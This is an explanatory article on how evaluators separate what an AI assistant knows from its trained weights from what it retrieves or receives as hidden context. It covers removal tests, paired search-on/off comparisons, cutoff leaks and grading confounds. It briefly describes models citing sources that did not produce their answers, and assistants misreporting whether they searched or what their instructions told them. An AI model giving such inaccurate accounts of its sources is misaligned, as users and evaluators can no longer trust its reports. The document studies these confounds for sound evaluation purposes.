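# Telling an AI assistant's own knowledge from what it looked up: methods and confounds in evaluation

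## Where an assistant's answer can come from

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a large language model inside a product. The model is a neural network that produces text. Its developer sets the network's numerical weights by training it on an enormous body of writing, and the weights then stay fixed until the next version comes out. The product adds instructions, a search tool and notes about the user. So when the assistant gets a fact right, the fact may have come from the weights, from a search, or from text that the developer placed in the conversation and the user never sees.

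Most users have little reason to care which of these sources an answer came from, but people who test assistants do. An evaluator who mistakes a looked-up fact for a remembered one will overrate the model, and one who makes the opposite mistake will credit the search tool with a fact the model could have stated without it. It is also hard to judge whether an assistant is honest about its own knowledge without knowing what that knowledge is.

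*Parametric knowledge* (from "parameters", another word for weights) is what a model can state using only its trained weights. It becomes sparse around the *knowledge cutoff*, the date after which the training data holds little or nothing. *Retrieved knowledge* is information added to the model's input during the conversation, usually through a search tool. *Hidden context* is text in the input that the user or evaluator does not see, such as the maker's standing instructions, stored memories or location data. The categories overlap slightly, since a web page that the software fetches but never displays is both retrieved knowledge and hidden context.

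### From question to answer

Google's developer documentation uses the question of who won Euro 2024, the European football championship, to show how its Gemini model searches. The question is a good one to trace because the event is recent enough that a model might search for the answer and old enough that it might not need to. A person can ask it through the consumer app or through the API (application programming interface), which lets a programmer's software send requests to a model and get structured data back. The two routes differ in what the model receives along with the question and in how much of the process they reveal.

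In the app, the model's input already contains text before the user types anything. Part of it is the *system prompt*, the maker's standing instructions. Anthropic's *System prompts* says the Claude apps start every conversation with one. A system prompt can include facts as well as instructions on how to behave. One Anthropic prompt describes events after Claude's cutoff and adds that Claude knows about them only from that description. For current models, Anthropic publishes only one version, for some chats with web search turned off. It does not publish the versions for chats with search on, so a user who asks about Euro 2024 with search available cannot look up what else was in the model's input. API callers can more easily check the model's instructions, because they write them and the apps' prompt does not apply.

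An answer can also come from the user's personal material. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources. Someone who discussed the final with ChatGPT last month may therefore have unknowingly put the answer into today's conversation. A Sources panel under some replies shows which of these items contributed, though OpenAI warns that it may not show every factor. To exclude existing memories and custom instructions, a tester can start a temporary chat in "Unpersonalized" mode.

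Parametric knowledge also depends on which model gets the question, since different models have different weights. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* described a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed and what the user asked for. The API gave developers direct access to the reasoning models. Users now have more control over the choice. OpenAI writes that on the Plus and Pro plans, the Instant setting no longer moves up to a higher thinking level for complex requests. But ChatGPT can still change models partway through. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, it switches to GPT-5.6 Thinking when a subscriber on the $200 plan uses up the weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro. A long test session in the app can therefore mix answers from two sets of weights,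 whereas an API caller names the model in each request.

With the main developer tools, the model decides whether to search, so a search tool can be switched on without a search taking place. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information and answers directly when it draws on established facts. OpenAI's main developer interface also lets the model choose, but its older search interface always retrieves something before answering. In the ChatGPT app, the user can force a search or let the assistant decide.

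An assistant can also fetch facts with tools other than web search. The programmer Simon Willison asked Claude to list its tools, and the list he published in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* includes separate tools for weather, sports data and past conversations. A football result could come from the sports tool without a web search.

If the model does search, it writes its own query, such as "UEFA Euro 2024 winner" in Google's example. Consumer apps may also draw on information about the user. *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, from OpenAI, explains that the assistant may use saved memories and a rough location based on the user's internet address. If a vegan in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, the assistant may search for "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". This hidden context then affects what the search retrieves. API callers can usually read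 the queries. Anthropic and Google show them in their sample responses, and according to OpenAI's developer documentation they are included "usually (but not always)".

The results then go through some trimming. In Anthropic's basic version every search result enters the model's input. In newer versions Claude first writes and runs code that filters the results and passes on only the relevant parts. OpenAI offers settings for how much result text the model receives. What an API caller gets to see of all this is thinner than one might expect:

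- Anthropic returns each result's address, title and age, with the page text in encrypted form, plus up to 150 readable characters for each citation. When code does the filtering, the response also contains that code's result blocks.
- OpenAI can return the full list of addresses the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations.
- Google's sample response contains the query and the cited addresses but no page text.

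A caller can open the same addresses to see what is on each page, but the model may have received only part of it.

Finally, the model writes its answer. In Gemini's sample answer, the claim that Spain beat England 2-1 in the final links to Al Jazeera, and the claim that this was Spain's record fourth title links to UEFA. ChatGPT users may get citations, and may also see a Sources button with other relevant links. If the model never searched, an app user sees an answer with no links, which looks much the same whether the fact came from the weights or from the system prompt.

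### Support and dependence

Suppose the reader clicks the UEFA link and finds that the page records Spain's fourth title. The page then *supports* the answer, meaning that it states or implies it. The answer *depends* on the page only if the assistant would have answered differently without it. People often confuse support with dependence, probably because a footnote in a human essay usually suggests both.

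Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, made this distinction for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents and a model answers from them. They call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also had a causal effect on the statement.

The removal test for dependence is easy to write down. Let *q* be the question together with everything else in the model's input, and let *s* be the source under examination. Write M(*q*, *s*) for the model's answer with the source present and M(*q*) for its answer without it. The answer depends on *s* if

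$$M(q, s) \neq M(q)$$

where the comparison is of content and not of wording. Assistants usually pick their words with some randomness, so a single pair of runs can differ by luck. A more careful version compares how often a given answer *a* appears over many runs:

$$D(s) = P(a \mid q, s) - P(a \mid q)$$

If a model answered "Spain" in 98 runs out of 100 with the page and 40 out of 100 without it, *D*, the difference between the two rates, would be 0.58. An evaluator can remove a page from the input but cannot easily remove one fact from the weights, so this test lets them measure dependence on the supplied text but only infer parametric knowledge by elimination.

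An answer can depend on a document that doesn't support it. For example, a page headed "Heartbreak for England in the Euro 2024 final" might lead a model to answer "Spain" when it would otherwise have given an uncertain answer, even if the page never mentions Spain. The reverse case, in which a document supports an answer that didn't depend on it, probably matters more in practice. A model can produce an answer from its weights and then cite whichever document seems to fit, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization.

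In one experiment, researchers copied a short phrase from a model's answer into a document the model had not cited for that phrase, then asked the question again. The model was Command R+, which is trained to cite its sources. It cited the altered document in 57% of the scored cases when they added the phrase to a retrieved document it had passed over, and in 12% when they added it to a randomly chosen document.

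Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They also measured how often the model cites the same document with nothing planted in it, which the original experiment did not. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When they added four words of that answer to a plot summary of an unrelated Batman episode, the model cited the plot summary instead, although the Ledger article was still there. The citation moved in this way for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cited sentences on three sets of questions with Wikipedia passages, and for 2.9% on a set with general web passages.

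The gap between 57% and these figures partly reflects differences in model and scoring, in addition to any real difference, and Khan and Bhuyan's experiment had better controls. Neither experiment shows that the answers came from memory. In the Joker case, the model may well have read the name in the Ledger article both times. But the citation changed, which is enough to show that a citation can point to a supporting passage without recording where the answer came from.

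### When both sources give the same answer

Every current model can answer the question *q*, "What is the capital of France?" Without any documents, M(*q*) is "Paris". With a retrieved page *s* containing "Paris is the capital of France", M(*q*, *s*) is also "Paris". By the removal test, the answer does not depend on the page.

Even if the model gives the same answer without the page, it may have copied the word from the page when the page was there, and would have relied on its weights only if the page had been missing. This is an *overdetermined answer*, one that the weights and the supplied text would each have produced alone. The removal test correctly shows that the page made no difference to what the user read, but it doesn't show which source the model used. The text of the answer doesn't show this either, since "Paris" is the same from both sources, and a citation to the page would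 be correct in both cases.

Retrieved documents can also be redundant with each other. If a model does not know a fact and a search returns two pages that both contain it, removing either page alone does not change the answer, and a careless tester would conclude that the answer depended on neither. The tester has to remove both pages at once to detect the dependence.

In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a general problem because search results often overlap with a model's training text. They look for traces inside the network instead, but do not claim to certify the source of any single answer.

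Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) give some idea of how common the overlap is in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*. They took names from Wikipedia passages and used three kinds of prompt to check whether a model could produce each name without seeing the passage. Models of seven to eight billion parameters, small by current standards, produced roughly half the names. For those names, giving the model the original passage would make its answer overdetermined. Larger models presumably store more facts, so their share should be higher.

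### What an evaluator needs to know

How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. An evaluator who wants to know what the model's weights hold needs M(*q*), which comes from a *closed-book test*, where the model answers without any tools or documents. Cutting off access to the live web is not enough. OpenAI, for instance, lets API callers do this for its search tool, but the tool then works from stored pages, so the test is not closed-book.

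Someone who wants to know what the whole product can do should leave every feature on, because it hardly matters for that purpose whether an answer such as "Paris" came from a retrieved page or from the model's weights. The main task is to record the configuration (model, thinking level, memory settings, date) so that another tester could reproduce it.

An assistant's honesty about what it knows is hard to judge because the evaluator needs to know what the weights hold, what was in the input, and what the assistant said about both. An assistant misreports if it claims to have looked something up when no search took place, or if it denies having any information about an event that its system prompt describes. But if it writes "I already knew that" about the capital of France when its input includes a page on France, the evaluator may have no way to check the statement.

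Some answers have no single source because they combine retrieved text with what the model learned in training. Suppose a model whose training ended before Euro 2024 is asked for the capital of the country that won it. A retrieved match report supplies "Spain", the weights supply "Madrid", and the answer fails if either is missing. In the Paris example, by contrast, either source alone was enough. Brink and colleagues define their task as finding the *dominant* source behind an output, which allows for a mixture. They also cite a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues, which found that signals from memory and from supplied text travel through largely separate parts of a network and persist side by side.

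Breaking an answer into separate claims helps to trace where it came from, but the source of some claims remains unclear. A sample response in Anthropic's search documentation gives the mathematician Claude Shannon's birth date and birthplace (Petoskey, Michigan) in one sentence with a single Wikipedia citation. The readable part of the citation includes the date but ends before any mention of a birthplace. The birthplace may have come from further down the page or from the model's weights, and an API caller could not tell which from the response.

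## Comparing answers with search switched off and on

A caller who wants to know where Claude got Shannon's birthplace can apply the removal test by asking again with search off and seeing whether Claude still answers "Petoskey". An evaluator who asks several hundred questions, each first closed-book and then with search, is running a *paired test*.

### The four cells

Each question in a paired test ends up in one of four cells. The model is right both times, right only with search (a *gained* answer), right only without it (a *lost* answer), or wrong both times. Write *B*, *G*, *L* and *W* for the number of questions in each cell, in that order, and *N* for the total. The closed-book accuracy is (*B* + *L*)/*N* and the accuracy with search is (*B* + *G*)/*N*, so the difference between them is

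$$A_{\text{on}} - A_{\text{off}} = \frac{G - L}{N}$$

The formula no longer contains *B*, the number an evaluator most needs to separate the sources. Of the answers the model gets right with search, the share it could also have given without search is *B*/(*B* + *G*), which the two accuracies alone don't determine.

Comparing a model's accuracy with and without search can leave wide uncertainty about how many of the questions it got right with search it could also have answered without it. In *AdaSearch*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Search-R1, a seven-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained to use a search engine by rewarding it for right answers. It scored 39.4% with search and 27.6% when told to rely on its own knowledge. The share of its correct answers with search that it could also have given without search could be anywhere from zero, if it lost all of its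 closed-book answers when it searched, to 70%, if it kept them all. The model searched every time, so it gave no sign of telling the questions it could answer on its own from those it needed search for.

Scores from different sets of questions are even harder to compare. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a group of factuality tests from Google, has one part for closed-book recall and another for search. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro made 35% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the recall part and 55% fewer on the search part. Better memory may explain some of the improvement on the search questions, but measuring how much would require asking those same questions with search switched off.

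Even with all four cells filled in, random variation can look like an effect of search. If a model gets a question right half the time from memory and is asked it twice without search, there is a one in four chance that it will be wrong and then right, which looks exactly like a gained answer. Evaluators can measure this variation by running the closed-book condition twice and counting how many answers change. To label questions as known or unknown, Lin and colleagues sampled several closed-book answers to each question and counted it as known only if enough of them were right.

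### A paired test of two commercial models

In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) ran a paired test on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, both small models for their time. The main set has 783 questions about facts from before May 2024, the earlier of the two models' stated cutoffs. One question is which year the Dodgers last played the Yankees in the World Series before October 2008 (the answer is 1981). Kale checked by hand that the right answer to each question appeared in the first one or two Google results.

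Each model answered every question twice, once with search disabled and once with the option to search up to twice. Kale counted an answer as right only if it exactly matched an accepted wording. With search available, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 0.523 to 0.846 and Haiku's from 0.414 to 0.747, but the models' stated confidence became a worse guide to whether they were right.

Haiku searched on 607 of the 783 questions, and Kale sorted those into the four cells:

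| | Right with search | Wrong with search |
|---|---|---|
| **Right closed-book** | 218 | 26 |
| **Wrong closed-book** | 246 | 117 |

Haiku gave 464 right answers after searching, but it had also given 218 of them (47%) closed-book. An evaluator who saw only the search run, where every answer followed a query and a page of results, would have credited search with all 464, nearly twice as many as it added. Search corrected 246 of the 363 answers that Haiku had got wrong closed-book. However, Haiku also got 26 questions wrong after searching, out of the 244 it had answered correctly closed-book.

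Kale groups the cells differently, counting an answer that was right both times as a benefit of search, because the search verified it, and an answer that was wrong both times as a harm. This makes some sense for a company deciding whether searches are worth paying for. But it would mislead anyone trying to trace where answers came from, because it counts 218 facts that the weights already held as benefits of search, and 117 errors that were also made without search as harms.

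Search results also can't explain all of the improvement in the table. Haiku's accuracies work out to about 324 right answers closed-book and 585 with search available, a rise of 261. The net rise was 220 on the questions where it searched (246 gained minus 26 lost). The other 41 or so came from the 176 questions where Haiku could have searched but didn't, so no web page entered its input.

The most likely explanation is the prompt. In the closed-book run, Kale told the models that they were experts at answering "based on provided context", although there was no context. Kale also asked for the answer in JSON, a structured data format, and warned against fabrication. In the run with search available, Kale asked for plain text and left out the mention of context and the warning. A cautious model may well decline to answer more often when the prompt contains such a warning and the promised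 context is missing. If so, some of the 246 gained answers probably also came from the change of prompt. A cleaner test would use the same wording in both runs and change only the tool setting.

Kale's matching table for GPT-5-mini can't be used for this kind of calculation, because it conflicts with the model's overall accuracy. The table has 243 closed-book successes among 681 searched questions. Even if the model had answered all 102 other questions correctly, it would have only 345 successes, and an accuracy of 0.523 requires about 409.

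Smaller models can lose far more than Haiku did. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) tested a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that Khan and Bhuyan used in their citation experiment. Pandey compared its closed-book answers to 756 questions with those it gave after reading a passage that contained the right answer. Accuracy rose by only 4.2 percentage points, because the model gained about 90 correct answers but lost about 58, or 42% of those it had got right from memory.

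The loss is probably somewhat overstated. Pandey chose passages that contained the words of the answer, but some may not have answered the question. A passage containing "1981", for example, may have nothing to do with baseball. Pandey found much the same result after dropping the 15% of passages that scored lowest, so poor passages are unlikely to explain all of the loss. Still, anyone who had only the two accuracies would have seen a gain of four points and taken it for a small, harmless effect.

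### Questions the weights cannot answer

A paired test on old facts always leaves some answers that could have come from either source. An evaluator can reduce their number by asking about things that the weights cannot contain. Kale made a second set of 288 questions for this purpose by removing the dates from questions in the main set and asking about the present, such as who the finance minister of South Sudan is. Kale kept only questions whose answers had changed after February 2025, the later of the two stated cutoffs, and tested both models on 13 and 14 November 2025, before the answers had much time to change again.

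GPT-5-mini searched on 252 of these questions and Haiku on 262. Neither model answered any question correctly when it did not search, as expected if the weights did not hold the answers. Their correct answers, about 197 for GPT-5-mini and 175 for Haiku, therefore very probably depended on retrieved pages, so the overall accuracies of 68.4% and 60.8% mostly measure searching and reading.

The scores with search on are not high, given that a simple Google query would have found the answers. After searching, GPT-5-mini was still wrong on about 55 questions and Haiku on about 87. Kale blames poorly written queries. That is plausible, but Kale did not examine the pages the searches returned, and the models may sometimes have found the right page and still given the outdated answer from memory.

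A question about a recent event can still have an answer that the model learned in training. Another of Kale's questions is who was Rwanda's environment minister before Bernadette Arakwiye. Its key date is August 2025, safely after both cutoffs, but the right answer is Valentine Uwamariya, who had the job before that date. A model that learned her name in training could answer correctly without knowing about Arakwiye. A model could also guess correctly, for instance when a deputy takes over from a leader.

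In *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025) studied a technique that turns retrieved documents into small temporary changes to a model's weights. They built a set of questions about facts newer than the model, because with facts the model had already learned, they could not have told whether a right answer came from those changes or from the original training.

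An evaluator can also invent facts. Suppose a test document describes a company called Varnholt Optics and names its founder as Ines Madaki. If neither the company nor the founder exists, a model that names Madaki almost certainly got the name from the document. Invented facts also do not go out of date.

Tests with invented facts have their own drawbacks. A live search engine cannot find an invented company such as Varnholt Optics unless the evaluator publishes a page about it, and a developer may then collect that page for training. A model may also behave differently when it has no answer in memory. It may search more readily, or trust the document more than it would trust a page about a company it knows. These tests can show that a model is able to use a document, but they are a poor guide to how often it does so when it already has an answer.

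Researchers who train their own models can limit what a model knows instead of changing the questions. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models that learned few facts about particular people and places because they were trained on anonymised text. On LAMA, a test of factual recall, a three-billion-parameter version scored 3.8% closed-book, compared with 40.3% for the same kind of model trained on ordinary text. If a model like this gives an answer that appears in a document it was shown, there is little doubt that the answer came from the document. Outside evaluators cannot use this method on a finished commercial assistant because they cannot retrain it.

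### When a cutoff is not a clean line

All tests that use recent facts depend on knowing when the model's knowledge stops. Developers usually publish a date, called the *stated cutoff*. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, for example, gives March 2026. The *effective cutoff*, after which the model knows little or nothing, can differ from the stated one and can vary by subject.

A model's effective cutoff may be earlier than its stated one because people go on writing about an event for years. Training text that runs up to March 2026 will contain much more about an election in 2023 than about one in February 2026, and the model may have almost no knowledge of the later one. The effective cutoff may also be later than the stated one, for instance if the developer adds newer material in the final stages of training, when the model learns how to behave in conversation.

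Kale's question sets partly allow for uncertainty about the cutoff. For GPT-5-mini, the old facts date from before May 2024 and the new ones from after February 2025, so neither set includes facts from the uncertain months around its cutoff. Haiku has no such margin on the later side, because a fact that changed in March 2025 counts as new for a model with a stated cutoff in February. An evaluator can check for leaks directly by asking all the "new" questions closed-book and discarding any that the model gets right. Kale doesn't report doing this. The zero score without search is partial evidence against leaks, but it covers only the few questions on which the models chose not to search.

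Sets of recent questions also go out of date as newer models are released. Kale's answers were true in November 2025, before the stated cutoff of Gemini 3.6 Flash, so its training data may include many of them. With that model, the questions no longer rule out training as the source of a correct answer. The same problem can arise within one product, because a developer can replace a model with one that has newer training data and keep the same name. Kale avoided this by calling dated versions of both models through the API. A person who repeats a test in a consumer app a few months later may be testing a different model without knowing it.

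A recent fact can also reach a model through its system prompt, without any search. One of Anthropic's system prompts, described earlier, told Claude about events after its cutoff. A correct answer about such an event in the app would show that the answer didn't come from the weights, but not that Claude searched for it.

### Leaks from the future in forecasting tests

Forecasting tests have a stricter version of the cutoff problem. Waiting for real events to happen is slow, so evaluators often ask a model to forecast a past event as if it had not happened yet. The event has to fall after the model's effective cutoff, and anything the model retrieves has to come from before the event. Otherwise the model may have learned the outcome in training or may look it up.

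Search engines let users restrict results by date, but the filter uses the date attached to a page, and the text on the page may be newer. Suppose a model has to forecast the result of a June election using only pages from before 1 June. A news site may have published a profile of one candidate in April and added a line in July calling her the president-elect. The filter would let the page through because of its April date. An unedited article can also reveal the result if the site displays current headlines around it.

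The order of the search results can also hint at the outcome. A search engine that ranks pages by how many people have read or linked to them since publication may put the winner's old interviews above the loser's. The model then receives more about the candidate who won, even though no single page reveals the outcome.

These leaks make a model look better at forecasting than it is, and they are hard to spot from its answers because a good forecast and a leaked outcome can read much the same. The evaluator can check the text the model received for anything written after the event. A safer option is to have the model search a frozen collection of documents. Lin and colleagues, for reasons unrelated to forecasting, had their models search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which cannot contain anything from 2019. The safest option is to ask about events that have not happened yet and wait for the outcomes.

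### Why closed-book scores can be too low

A model's weights may hold more than its evaluator expects because of a recent update or an old page. The model may also fail to produce a fact in the closed-book run even though its weights hold it. In a paired test, this makes search look more useful than it is, because a fact that seems to come from a page may already have been in the weights.

#### Strict grading

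Exact-match scoring can mark a correct answer wrong because it uses a different name from the one on the list. For example, "RATP Group" and "RATP (Régie Autonome des Transports Parisiens)" are names for the same owner of a Paris metro station. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues, 2025) tried to correct for this by allowing models to write only standard names from a knowledge base. Llama-3.1-70B's F1 score, which penalises both missing and extra answers, rose from 32.3% to 46.0% on the paper's 19,137 general knowledge questions and from 8.7% to 32.0% on a harder, more specialised set.

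Some of that increase probably came from the list of names. For each question, the researchers allowed only names that appear in the knowledge base as answers to questions of the same type, which rules out many mistakes. When asked what the Washington Square Arch is made of, the model answered "marble" without the list and "Tuckahoe marble", the expected answer, with it. The model may have already known the variety, or the list may not have included plain "marble".

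Answer length causes a similar problem. Tang and colleagues give an example in which a correct short answer scores 1.0 on F1 but a correct detailed one scores only 0.33. They had another language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the official one, and the model agreed with human graders on 96.7% of 300 answers.

Grading mistakes do not necessarily cancel out between the two runs of a paired test. With search on, a model can copy the official form of a name from a web page, while from memory it may write an equally good variant that the grader rejects. The evaluator would then credit search with a gained answer, even though the model's answer from memory was also correct.

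#### Refusals

Models differ in how often they decline to answer when unsure. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a set of 1,000 short factual questions for testing models without tools, and the research group Epoch AI runs it on many models. In Epoch AI's results, Claude Haiku 4.5, given only the questions, declined to answer 82% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. Comparing how many questions each model answered correctly would have reflected their caution as much as their knowledge.

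OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, about the original version of the test, had already reported similar caution in the company's o1 models, which spend longer thinking and left more questions unanswered than GPT-4o. OpenAI suggested that the o1 models might be better at recognising what they did not know.

In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers. Among the models it retested, refusals fell from an average of 15% of questions to under 1%. The change reveals more of the knowledge stored in the models' weights, but it also lets in some lucky guesses. There should be few of these, since the questions are not multiple choice.

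Haiku 4.5 is also one of the two models in Kale's paired test, where the closed-book prompt warned against fabrication. Kale's questions are different and probably easier, so the 82% does not carry over. But a model this cautious may well know more than the 41.4% it got right, and refusals could easily explain the 41 extra answers that appeared without a search.

#### Phrasing

A model may produce a fact in response to one wording and not another, so Brink and colleagues used three kinds of prompt before deciding that a model did not know a name. A single closed-book failure is weak evidence that a model lacks a fact. Repeated failures across different wordings and samples are stronger evidence, but they cannot prove it.

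#### Training to look things up

A model that has learned to search before it answers may do badly when search is switched off. In *Search From the Start*, Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026) put search queries and results into the text from which small research models first learned language. For comparison, they trained ordinary models with the same amount of computing. They then trained both kinds further on conversations, some of which included searches.

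At the largest size, 3.3 billion parameters, the search-trained model scored 36.9% with web search and the ordinary model scored 36.8%, averaged over eight sets of questions. Closed-book, the search-trained model scored 5.0% and the ordinary one 15.4%. A paired test would therefore show search adding 32 points to the search-trained model and 21 to the ordinary one, even though they score about the same with search on.

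Ponkshe and colleagues take the low closed-book scores as a sign that the search-trained models memorised less. That is probably part of the explanation, but before the training on conversations, the search-trained model had scored 14.6% closed-book, close to the ordinary model's 16.7%. The prompts at that stage were different and included four worked examples, so the two sets of scores are not strictly comparable. Still, the later training was short and seems unlikely to have erased two thirds of what the search-trained model knew while barely affecting the ordinary model.

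Another of their measurements supports the same conclusion. Without asking for an answer, they compared the probability each model gave to the true value of a fact (such as Einstein's birth year, 1879) with the probability it gave to a false one (1889). At the end of training, the average preference for the true value, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.30 for the search-trained model and 0.38 for the ordinary model. That difference is small given margins of error of nearly 0.2, and much smaller than the threefold gap in closed-book accuracy. The search-trained model may well hold many facts that it no longer states when it has to answer without searching.

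These models are tiny by commercial standards, but developers also train commercial assistants to use search. For the same reason, an assistant in the habit of searching could look ignorant in a closed-book test.

### Current closed-book scores

The best current models know a great deal without searching. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a closed-book test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score runs from −100 to 100. Right answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it, and refusals leave it unchanged. At the test's release in November 2025, the best net score was 4.8, which means the top model gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones.

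On the newer version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, which implies that it gets about 12% wrong and declines or only partly answers the rest. The new version, released in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, so the improvement since 2025 is larger than the difference between the two net scores.

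A high closed-book score could also mean that a model was trained on the test questions. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps others private, and across 86 models the average net score on the two groups differed by only 0.2 points. Training on the published questions would have produced a larger gap. Epoch AI suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct was trained on the questions in *SimpleQA Verified*. Facts learned that way are still parametric knowledge, but they are weak evidence of how much else the model has learned.

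On *SimpleQA Verified*, Google DeepMind reported a closed-book score of 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro in December 2025, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *SimpleQA Verified* reports that models score close to 100% with tools switched on. This makes the four cells easy to estimate without a full paired test. If a model gets nearly everything right with search, then almost no questions can be in the lost cell (right without search but wrong with it), and the share of its right answers that it could have given from memory is roughly its closed-book score, which would be about 72% for Gemini 3 Pro.

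In everyday use the share is probably higher, because test builders deliberately choose hard questions. The original SimpleQA questions had to be difficult for GPT-4. *The FACTS Leaderboard* started from the kind of questions users ask, but kept only those that were hard for models. It also required every answer to be in Wikipedia, so that the fact was probably in a model's training data. A wrong answer on that test is therefore more likely to mean that the model failed to learn or recall the fact than that the fact was missing from its training data.

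### An API without tools is not the app

Evaluators usually run closed-book tests through the API, which is the right way to measure the knowledge stored in a model's weights. But API results don't reliably predict what a person will get from the app with search switched off, because the app still adds hidden context. To measure how much search contributes to the app's answers, an evaluator has to run the test in the app both with and without search, using the same memory settings.

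Even through the API, the model that answers may not be the one the evaluator named. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Anthropic's safety filters flagged a test question, the API returned a refusal. The evaluator could either count the refusal as a failure or enable a fallback that sent the question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis recorded this fallback on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index of AI ability. It also lists the leading closed-book result as "Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback)", so a few of those answers may have come from another model.

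## Whether search agents find answers or confirm what they already know

The two models in Kale's paired test could search at most twice per question, but a *search agent* may run dozens of searches before answering. A search agent consists of a model and a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools, instructions and a loop in which to use them. Developers compare agents by how many hard questions they get right. An agent can guess an answer from its weights and use the web only to check the guess, so a high score is not necessarily a sign of skill at searching.

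BrowseComp, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, gives search agents many chances to confirm an answer they already suspect. Its 1,266 questions have short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) discusses one question that gives clues about an unnamed state, including its population growth and the year its governor married, and asks for the state's bird. The answer is the mountain bluebird, the state bird of Idaho. A model that knows a lot about American states may guess Idaho straight away, and checking that guess takes much less work than searching for the state from the clues.

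Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LiveBrowseComp*, argue that agents often use search to confirm what they already know, so BrowseComp scores reflect both memory and search. They call this *intrinsic knowledge dependence*. Their evidence comes from three experiments on existing questions, followed by a new set of questions that models probably can't answer from training.

### Taking the tools away

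In the first experiment, Fan and colleagues had six models answer questions from BrowseComp and three other sets closed-book, without search tools. Each model had four tries per question, and a question counted as answered if any try was right (pass@4). MiniMax M2.5 scored highest on BrowseComp, at 44.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4%. With search tools, their scores were much closer, at 73.0% and 69.8%, but up to 61% of MiniMax's correct answers could have come from memory, compared with at most 29% of DeepSeek's. The real difference between these shares may be smaller, because DeepSeek took the closed-book test with its thinking mode off, while several other models had theirs on.

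Allowing four tries also rewards guessing. A model with the same chance *p* of success on every try at every question would have an expected score of

$$1-(1-p)^4$$

so a 14% chance per try is enough for a score of about 45%. The closed-book prompt told the models to make their best educated guess when unsure, and the clues often narrow the field. Four different guesses at a US state would include the right one 8% of the time even if the model had understood none of the other clues. MiniMax's 44.5% is therefore closer to a measure of how often the right answer was among the candidates it could think of. For a search agent that may be the more relevant figure, since an agent can check several candidates.

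Other models can answer far fewer of the questions from memory. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of BrowseComp without retrieval, while agents built on a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, averaged 1.5%. In *DeepStress* (2026), GPT-5-mini without retrieval scored 2% on a BrowseComp subset but 61% to 69% on HotpotQA, an older set of questions about Wikipedia articles. The share of a BrowseComp score that could come from memory therefore depends heavily on the model.

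Size doesn't fully explain these differences. MiniMax M2.5 is the smallest of the open models that Fan and colleagues list, yet it had the highest closed-book score on BrowseComp. It may have seen BrowseComp answers, or very similar practice material, during training. Fan and colleagues point out that broad general knowledge can have the same effect without such exposure. Both possibilities matter for a test of search because they let the model answer without searching.

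### A library that stays the same

The second and third experiments required control over what a search could find, which nobody has on the live web. An agent's score there also depends on the search engine and on what is online that week. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) removed this problem by replacing the web with a fixed library of 100,195 documents.

BrowseComp lists only questions and answers, so the researchers first gave each pair to OpenAI's o3 model and asked it to find web pages that supported every clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages and looking for missing ones. This left 830 questions that a person could answer in full from the documents. Each question has about six *evidence documents*, which support one or more clues, and about three of these are *gold documents*, which contain the answer. To make searching harder, the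 researchers added *hard negatives*, which are pages on related subjects that don't help answer the question. They found these by having GPT-4o split each question into simpler searches and collecting the Google results.

With the library fixed, an experimenter can change the model and keep the retriever (the program that picks documents for a query), or do the reverse. Chen and colleagues compared BM25, which matches keywords, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural network that matches by meaning:

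| Model | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% |

The better retriever added 14 points to GPT-5's score and more than doubled GPT-4.1's. When GPT-4.1 received all the evidence documents directly, it answered 93.5% of the questions, so its main difficulty had been finding the documents rather than reading them.

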